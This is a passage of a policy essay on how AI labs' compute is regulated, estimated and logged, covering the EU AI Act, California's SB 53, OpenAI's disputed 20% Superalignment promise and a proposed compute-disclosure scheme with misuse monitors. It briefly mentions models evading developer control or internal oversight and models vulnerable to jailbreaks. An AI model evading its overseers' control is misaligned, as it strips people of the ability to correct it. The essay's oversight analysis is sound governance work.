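The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's abilities and its number of business users.

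By counting cumulative compute, the Act avoids the American proposal's difficulty with separate runs. Recital 111 includes pre-training (the main initial stage), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, so a developer can't stay below 10^25 by dividing a model's training into stages. Once a model passes the threshold, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

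Article 53 and Annex XI impose a duty closer to record-keeping. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained each model, including the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty also covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though some open-source models are exempt.

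The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer estimate training compute either from its hardware (chip-hours and achieved speed) or from the model's design and training data. They accept any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The hardware method needs much the same information as the job records discussed earlier, so a developer that uses it has to keep at least some of those records. But the AI Office is entitled mainly to the resulting description of the model. It learns, for example, that training a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 80 days, but not what the developer's other chips were doing then.

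The guidelines treat a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model under the Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out how much compute it took to train, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own modification.

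This rule spares the many businesses that make small adjustments to a model. But the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A short fine-tuning run could remove a model's safeguards, or train it to favour one person, while using far less than a third of the original compute. The original developer can't use the one-third rule to escape its duties, since the guidelines treat its later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Even so, its updated compute total would barely change after such a run and wouldn't show the run's purpose.

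Most of the Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the EU market. Recital 97 excludes a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. However, the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a lab can't rely on this exclusion for its most capable models. The text is less clear about how the duties would work for such a model if it never reached the market.

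Article 12 of the Act does require logs, but for a different purpose. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. These systems must automatically record events while they operate, so that the companies responsible can identify risks and monitor their performance. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months.

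An Article 12 log therefore records how a system behaves in a particular use, and need not cover chips or training. For certain systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as their faces, the log must include when each use started and ended and who checked the results. A similar record of who used a frontier model, and when, would be more useful for checking a lab's leaders than a total of training FLOP. But Article 12 does not apply to an executive's private use of a general-purpose model for work outside the high-risk categories.

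### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). A California Assembly committee's analysis called SB 53 a light-touch approach based on transparency.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services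 within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours.

Most of the remaining duties apply only to the large companies. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and a review of the risks before a company uses a model extensively internally. The company must also consider the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. SB 53 covers extensive internal use more explicitly than the EU's Act does.

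Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

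Of all the provisions in the laws examined here, these summaries come closest to a recurring record of internal use, but they report a company's conclusions about risk. A developer could summarise its assessment without listing which staff used a model, for what purpose or on how many chips. The state would not receive the data needed to test the conclusions either. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits of certain systems before passing the bill.

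Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory with investors but no products could train a model using 10^26 operations and still not have to send the state summaries of internal use. If it also never released the model, it would have no release to describe in a public report, and the state might hear from it only after an incident.

SB 53 partly compensates for these gaps by protecting employees who speak up. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. Frontier developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or, with reasonable cause, a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they show that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent and legitimate reasons for its conduct.

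The main limitation is that covered employees include only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The narrow definition is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect misuse of compute, because an engineer who runs the scheduler, or an accountant who sees an unexplained project on the cloud bill, is among the people most likely to notice it but may have no safety responsibilities. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct, but odd use of a cluster is not necessarily illegal.

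The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as a large developer making a materially false statement or failing to report an incident. At the $2 an hour used earlier, a 10^26 run costs about $138 million in chip time, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of the cost of one run. A public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine.

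### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted broadly similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's law as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

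When Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025, the version of RAISE awaiting the governor's signature required developers to report a wider range of incidents than SB 53 did. Incident reports are useful for the public record, but they come after an event and contain little about normal operations. None of the three subjects in AEI's description is a log of how a company divides its compute.

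### A leader's seizure of power is not among the named risks

The laws also differ in which dangers they name. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a model that helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

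SB 53 protects the public much more clearly against models that escape their developers' control than against developers who use that control illegitimately. Suppose the head of a lab used a frontier model to break into rivals' computers, blackmail officials and plan an illegal takeover of the government. Because the lab head would be overseeing the model and it would be under its user's control, the plan would seem to fall outside the definition unless it involved one of the listed kinds of weapon, however many people it harmed.

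Executive Order 14110 required companies to report who owned and held the weights of powerful models, which could have helped an official identify a concentration of power. But the order did not name a developer's own leaders as a threat. In explaining its proposed rule, BIS named foreign adversaries and "non-state actors" who might use models for dangerous activities. Officials could read "non-state actors" to include a lab's leaders, though nothing in the explanation suggests that BIS had them in mind.

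The EU's definitions are broader. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and recital 110 mentions negative effects on democratic processes. An attempted seizure of power would probably qualify. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for these models lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other risks, and a conscientious one could include misuse by its own leadership, although the leadership would still be supervising the assessment.

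These omissions affect which records a developer has to keep. Someone investigating a model that evades control needs evidence of the model's behaviour and of failed safeguards, whereas someone investigating a chief executive needs records of access and permission. If a law never mentions misconduct by a developer's leaders, the developer can comply fully without keeping those access and permission records.

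### Is training compute a good proxy?

Training compute is also contested as a trigger because legislators are concerned about what models can do, and compute measures that only indirectly. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models in late 2025 fell below California's threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, still found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

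Better training methods make a fixed threshold less reliable over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. That is well below the American thresholds and only just above the European one. Cheaper chips also let more companies pass 10^26. The threshold could eventually cover many unremarkable models while missing some highly capable ones. The growing role of computation at the time of use, discussed earlier, makes the threshold even less reliable.

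*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before SB 53, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. According to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report concluded that training compute alone was not the best way to decide which companies to regulate, because it doesn't reflect how people use a model in practice. The report did find that compute could work as an easy initial filter for finding companies that may need closer scrutiny.

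The main argument for using compute as a trigger is that developers can estimate it before they train a model. The American proposal for six months' notice and the EU's two-week rule both depend on developers being able to forecast a run's total FLOP. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but testers can't run them until the model exists. The tests are also expensive, and their results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out those abilities.

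A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone. A university or start-up can check in minutes that it is far below 69 million GPU-hours, and then it has nothing more to do. BIS concluded that its rule would have no significant impact on small entities, because they don't typically have the computing power needed to cross the thresholds. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities might require the same start-up to pay for tests to find out whether it was covered.

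Regulators can also change the thresholds. Executive Order 14110 let Commerce revise the ones it set, and the EU's Act lets the Commission amend those in the Act. In California, the Department of Technology must report annually from 2027 on whether the state should update its definitions. Revision is difficult because more efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, while the growing number of companies above it is a reason to raise it. A regulator that raises the threshold to limit the number of companies covered may miss the efficiently trained models it was worried about.

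In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's approach for years. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. They say SB 53 aims to produce evidence for later policies by having companies disclose their practices while government bodies verify the claims. They also say California will have to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and respond to the possible full automation of AI research.

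Their argument supports requiring compute logs from developers that SB 53 already covers. Evidence of compute use becomes hard to recover later, and requiring developers to keep it doesn't commit the state to any particular limit. One objection is that a young regulatory system already has plenty to absorb. The Office of Emergency Services would gain little from thousands of job records without staff who could interpret them. But the office wouldn't have to read every record that developers keep, and a large developer's scheduler already produces many of the entries.

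The objection that compute is a poor proxy also matters less for logging than for deciding which models are dangerous. A company that has trained a model with 10^26 operations almost certainly has a large fleet of chips, whatever the model can do, so the threshold is a reasonable way to choose which companies should log their compute. SB 53 partly takes this approach. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold, but its main duties then concern only models of that size.

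A logging law could use the same definition and cover all of the company's workloads, including small models, experiments and internal use. It would still miss an efficient developer that has never reached 10^26 FLOP. A second test based on the number of chips a company owns or rents could cover such a developer, and would also cover laboratories with no revenue.

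## What outsiders can see of who controls AI compute

A test based on the number of chips a company owns or rents requires a count, and outsiders can already make a rough one without any log, using power figures, company accounts and satellite images. This weakens one common argument for compulsory logs, that they would expose concentration of power. The argument also fails to distinguish between one company controlling a large share of the world's AI chips and a few people inside a company controlling what its chips do. Public evidence on the first is fairly good, but evidence on the second comes mostly from unnamed employees talking to journalists.

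### Counting a lab's chips from outside

The most careful public estimates of compute by developer come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover five American labs and include everything each lab uses for research, training and inference. These are the figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
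| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI's methodology page for these estimates has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000.

OpenAI is the easiest of the five to estimate because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. Suppose a lab adds 100 megawatts when the matching year of Nvidia sales consists of a million H100s that draw 1,500 watts each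 and a million older A100s that draw 1,000. H100s account for 60% of the power those chips draw, so Epoch AI would estimate that the lab had added 60 megawatts of H100s, or 40,000 chips, and 40 megawatts of A100s.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably means the power that its computing equipment draws, but it may include cooling and other overheads, in which case the true fleet is smaller. Epoch AI therefore runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and reports the median and the range that holds 90% of the results. It also checked its estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough at the prices of the time to be renting about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree well for 2025, but for 2024 the spending method gives about a third more.

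The Anthropic figure has a weaker basis. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI may have had reasons to make a competitor look small. The figure could also be too high, because the memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, while its reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. A single campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held an estimated 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is at least plausible.

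For Google DeepMind, the calculation starts with the chips its parent company owns:

4.98 million owned × 69% up and running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million.

The 46% is the least certain part of the calculation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the Cloud half, because many business customers use them there, and 57% of the other half. It says these shares involve "significant guesswork". The calculation for Meta is also uncertain because Meta uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see as well, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the lab's share "vibe-sy".

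The widest intervals in the table are wide mainly because outsiders don't know how two companies divide their chips internally. The top of DeepMind's range is two and a half times the bottom, compared with about 1.3 times for SpaceXAI, which used nearly all of its data centres itself until 2026.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by then, but some were still in transit or waiting to be installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of that total. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%. All five labs together probably had less than half.

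No single lab was close to dominating the supply, but the shares could change quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the supply and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Rough annual totals would be enough to follow that trend.

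The gaps in coverage are a more serious problem. The estimates leave out Chinese developers, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier projects.

### Owning chips and using them

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, roughly a quarter of the world's total and nearly three times what OpenAI uses. But by the median estimates, DeepMind had slightly less compute available than OpenAI, because Google rents many of its chips to customers and uses others for products outside frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

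A ranking by ownership can therefore differ considerably from a ranking by use. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis worth about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal didn't change who owns the chips, so a table of owners would stay the same, while a table of users would show more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2023 moving from one lab to a direct competitor.

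Counting compute by user shows who decides what runs on the chips from day to day, while counting it by owner shows who has leverage when a contract comes up for renewal or the user and owner have a dispute. A table of users alone would make Anthropic look more independent than it is, because Google is its investor, supplier and competitor.

Some compute is hard to assign to any one company. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, using perhaps a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI couldn't have moved those machines to research. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total as far as it can, but includes similar capacity in Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Whether such capacity is counted can change an estimate by 10% to 25%, so any law that required companies to report their totals would have to specify whether to include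 it.

### What company accounts add

Financial filings supply some of the firmest numbers. SpaceX stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its two Colossus sites provide about one gigawatt, which is partly why the range for SpaceXAI is so narrow. Nvidia reported in its annual report that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers.

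Outsiders can sometimes use a company's filing to rule things out. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported about $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, with only two customers each contributing more than 10% of it. Those two were very probably Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a large contract with CoreWeave the previous autumn, must therefore have spent less than $200 million there that quarter, so most of its new capacity was not yet in use.

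Companies deliberately make their filings less helpful. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which is mainly shared AI research. The figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to chips.

Anthropic's confidential filing for its own listing may be the most informative so far. According to Observer, citing Reuters' account of the document, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025 and has committed to at least $518 billion in future spending. The largest items are $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic must pay roughly 80% of its obligations whether or not it uses the capacity. However, it can largely cancel its SpaceX agreement, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

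The 2025 figure in the filing is also a modest test of the outside estimates. It falls within Epoch AI's range of about $5.7 billion to $8.2 billion, which Epoch based on a press report of $6.8 billion. A list of commitments by supplier is more useful than a log of Anthropic's jobs for identifying which suppliers could put pressure on the company, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does with the chips.

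Outsiders have only rough estimates of even the most basic division of a lab's compute, between research and serving customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025 and gave research a larger share in 2024. Financial reporting reveals little more detail than this about how a lab uses its compute.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A dispute at OpenAI is the best-documented case of outsiders needing more information about a lab's compute than they had. In July 2023 the company set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

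OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but these sources said leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

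The sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or shares. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. But another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If the five are right, the safety team may have lost chips because its leader had lost a struggle with the chief executive, which would concern anyone worried about concentrated power. The other account is compatible with managers preferring other projects throughout.

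The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, and offered several possible readings. To compare them, suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet at the end of that year. The true base could be larger, because "secured" might include chips on order.

| Reading of the promise | Chips in the first year | GPU-hours in the first year | GPU-hours over four years |
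|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,000 | 175 million | 701 million |
| 5% in every year | 5,000 | 44 million | 175 million |
| 1% in each of three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 9 million | 175 million |

In the first year, then, the team would get twenty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Because the promise refers to compute secured by a fixed date, the promised amount also quickly became a smaller share of the company's growing fleet. Twenty thousand chips would have been about 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 1% at the end of 2025.

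That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't, what percentage it was dedicating, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. The passage on the commitment gave no figure for actual use.

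OpenAI's reading is about half right. In its 2023 announcement, the company said it expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to the whole 20%. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than AI safety, and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts towards the 20% would stretch the original wording a good deal.

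Different records would have settled different parts of the argument:

| Point in dispute | Record that would have settled it |
|---|---|
| How much compute the promise covered | A register of the chips OpenAI was using, or had under contract, on 5 July 2023 |
| How much the Superalignment team used | The team account, chip type and GPU-hours of every job, month by month |
| Whether other teams did qualifying work | The project and purpose of each job, using a definition of alignment research fixed in advance |
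| Who refused the team's requests, and when | Each request for extra chips, with its date, its size, the decision and the name of the person who made it |
| What took priority | The project that received the chips instead |

Ordinary scheduler records can supply the second row, so OpenAI probably had the team's GPU-hours, but the senators had no right to see them. The fourth row is harder to fill, because a request that an executive turns down in a meeting never becomes a job. A log of workloads would show that a team used few chips, but not whether it had wanted more. A log meant to show how power works inside a lab would also need to include budget decisions.

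Complete records could not have shown whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027. On the third reading in the earlier table, a company could do very little until the final year without breaking the promise. Records would have shown whether the team was short of compute and, if so, who decided that it should be. A regulator or a board might care more about that than about the literal terms of the promise.

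### Competing for chips at Google

Reporting on Google in 2026 describes a similar struggle on a larger scale. In May, Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried an account of researchers who felt they were losing computing power to paying customers, while the search and cloud divisions competed for the same chips. Access to compute influenced which projects DeepMind's researchers pursued and which leaders they attached themselves to. Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its most important priorities. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), part of the same reporting, quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

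Google may make some compute decisions outside its formal process. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, sometimes overrides that process and moves compute to projects he considers important, according to people cited in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. They also say Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

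Brin no longer holds an executive title, but *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* cites a source who says that he used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can improve without human intervention. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he acted improperly, and founders of many companies have informal influence. But a scheduler's records would list the work as an ordinary research job under some engineer's name. The log would reveal Brin's part only if it had a field for whoever ordered the allocation and someone filled it in honestly.

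Outsiders can't tell which Google division is winning the competition for compute. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Google Cloud had beaten the Gemini model team. Google CEO Sundar Pichai has since given nearly the opposite account. He said in a podcast interview that equipping DeepMind for frontier research is "ground zero" for the company's decisions, and that Cloud is forgoing sales as a result, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. He did not disclose how much revenue Cloud was giving up, according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*.

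Both accounts could be true. When chips are this scarce, Cloud can turn customers away and DeepMind can still get less than it wants. Google's policy could also have changed between August and October. If Google published each division's share every quarter and stated the unit, outsiders could tell which explanation is right. When its finance chief said that half the company's compute went to Cloud, it wasn't clear whether she was counting power, money or calculations.

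### What a log would add, and whether to publish it

Logs would therefore expose concentration of power mainly within companies. Outsiders can already estimate a lab's total compute to within a factor of about two, and a published chip count would improve on that estimate as well as a log would, with less effort. But the public has to rely on leaks to learn who directs the chips and what they are used for, and leaks depend on an employee's willingness to take a risk. Leaks can also mislead, as the conflicting accounts at OpenAI show, and a company can ignore them more easily than a dated record of its own decisions.

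The log need not be public, and publishing it could reveal a lab's strategy to rivals. If Google's figures showed chips moving from long-term research to recursive self-improvement, rivals would know where Google expected the next advance. Labs also bargain with each other for capacity. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Meta's chief AI officer looking for chips, and Meta decided not to supply them for the time being. A public record of exactly how short of chips Anthropic was would have weakened its position in those talks.

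This objection is strong for detailed and current figures, but they aren't completely secret. Cloud providers know how many chips their customers rent, and some providers compete with those customers. Google, for example, can see a large part of Anthropic's capacity, which the public and most legislators can't.

Another objection is that a company's share of chips is a poor measure of its power, especially its political power. Google had more AI compute than anyone, but by August 2026 its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but devoted much of it to choosing advertisements. Chip counts also don't measure influence over a government, and a small group with exclusive access to the best model could do a lot of harm with a tiny fraction of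 a lab's compute. Readers might mistake a ranking of companies by compute for a ranking of how dangerous they are.

That is a good reason not to rely on totals, but a weaker reason to withhold them, since a company still can't train or run frontier models at scale without a large fleet of chips. It is also a reason to record who approved each large allocation, because those records would show who holds power more directly than any chip count.

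Summaries can address much of the concern about strategy. A company could report broad shares for research and customer service without naming projects. It could also round them, much as OpenAI appears to round its power disclosures to a tenth of a gigawatt. But rounding can hide a small team's share. If shares were rounded to the nearest five percentage points, a team with 20,000 chips would have appeared as 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and as 0% a year later. The company would also need to publish its total compute, or nobody could compare the shares with a promise made when its fleet was smaller.

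Delaying publication also protects a lab's strategy, particularly when its chip fleet can quadruple in a year. But with a long delay, the figures would come too late to stop anything. If OpenAI had published each quarter's compute shares three months after the quarter ended, the figures for the third and fourth quarters of 2023 would have come out before it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, in time for staff, senators or the board to ask questions. With a one-year delay, both sets of figures would have come out after the team was disbanded.

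Some entries are too sensitive to publish even after a delay, including the names of the people who approved or refused requests. A company could give those confidentially to a regulator or an outside auditor, though the public would then have to trust the recipient to act on them. Confidential access would still have been an improvement in 2024, because senators could have checked OpenAI's answer against the team's monthly GPU-hours and the list of refused requests without revealing anything to OpenAI's competitors.

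## The 2026 proposal for verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which a lab would regularly publish its compute shares and an outsider would check them. Lifland made the case for VCAD on 10 November on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Dean and Larsen published the method a week later. They aim for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability, so the records they propose are better suited to checking limits on research than to showing who holds power.

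Pacing had attracted considerable support over the summer. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. A week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*. One of its options would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Outsiders currently have no way to check shares like these.

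### A log of every workload

Dean and Larsen want each company to keep a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, with four kinds of entry. Research and development (R&D) entries cover jobs such as experiments and training runs. External inference means running models for customers, and internal inference is the company's own use of models, for instance as coding agents. Monitoring entries cover models that check other workloads for misuse. Every entry includes the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time window. The other fields vary:

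| Kind of workload | User | Model | Data | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Not required | Code and datasets | Workloads and AI agents that the job started, and the agent that started the job |
| External inference | Customer's API key or login | Yes | Tokens, plus the transcript unless the company has promised not to retain it | Whether the data feed into training |
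| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens, plus the transcript with the same exception | R&D jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Yes | Tokens, plus the transcript if the company may retain the monitored text | Workloads that the monitor checks |

An API key is a code that identifies an account when a program connects to a model. A token is a word or part of a word.

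In the paper's mock-up log, a customer sends 41 million tokens through a model called "m5". A monitoring entry for a misuse classifier has the same token count, so the classifier presumably read all of that customer's traffic. An internal entry shows someone using "m6-preview", apparently a model the company hasn't released. A regulator with access to the log could therefore find the date when staff began using such a model, and a duty triggered by internal use would depend on that date.

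Entries need links between them because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a dataset and the agent launches 40 experiments. Without links, an auditor would see 40 separate jobs and might not realise that they belonged to one project. Slurm's standard job records, described earlier, identify the user and the machines but don't include these links.

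The scheme has no field for who approved or rejected a workload, which was one of the points in dispute at OpenAI. It also omits the fraction of rated speed that each job achieved, so the reported shares would measure chip time rather than computation performed.

### From entries to percentages

To add up the entries, the company has to convert GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion can change the result a lot. If a lab uses a million GPU-hours on GB200 chips for research and another million on Trainium2 chips for customers, the split is even in raw hours, but at Epoch AI's conversion rates research gets about 79% and customers 21%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the rates they use.

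AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. The core activities are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports these activities. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.

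Their example company divides its compute like this:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | All R&D except work with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Serving customers | 19% | Models that customers use through an API, a website or a desktop program |
| Idle | 7% | Spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Models that check for misuse |
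| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | R&D with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Customer inference used in training | 2% | Work for customers that the company also trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as part of external inference, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 19% for external inference excludes it. A simpler version of their example gives capabilities research 66%, apparently by combining the 64% and the 2%. They compare this with a disclosure from a company under pacing, which uses 20% of its compute for capabilities research and 51% to serve customers.

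The example table has no separate row for internal inference, which includes evaluations, internal coding agents and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Instead, the company would divide this compute between capabilities and safety work. This split is enough to check a research cap, but readers of the published table couldn't tell how much the company was using its own models.

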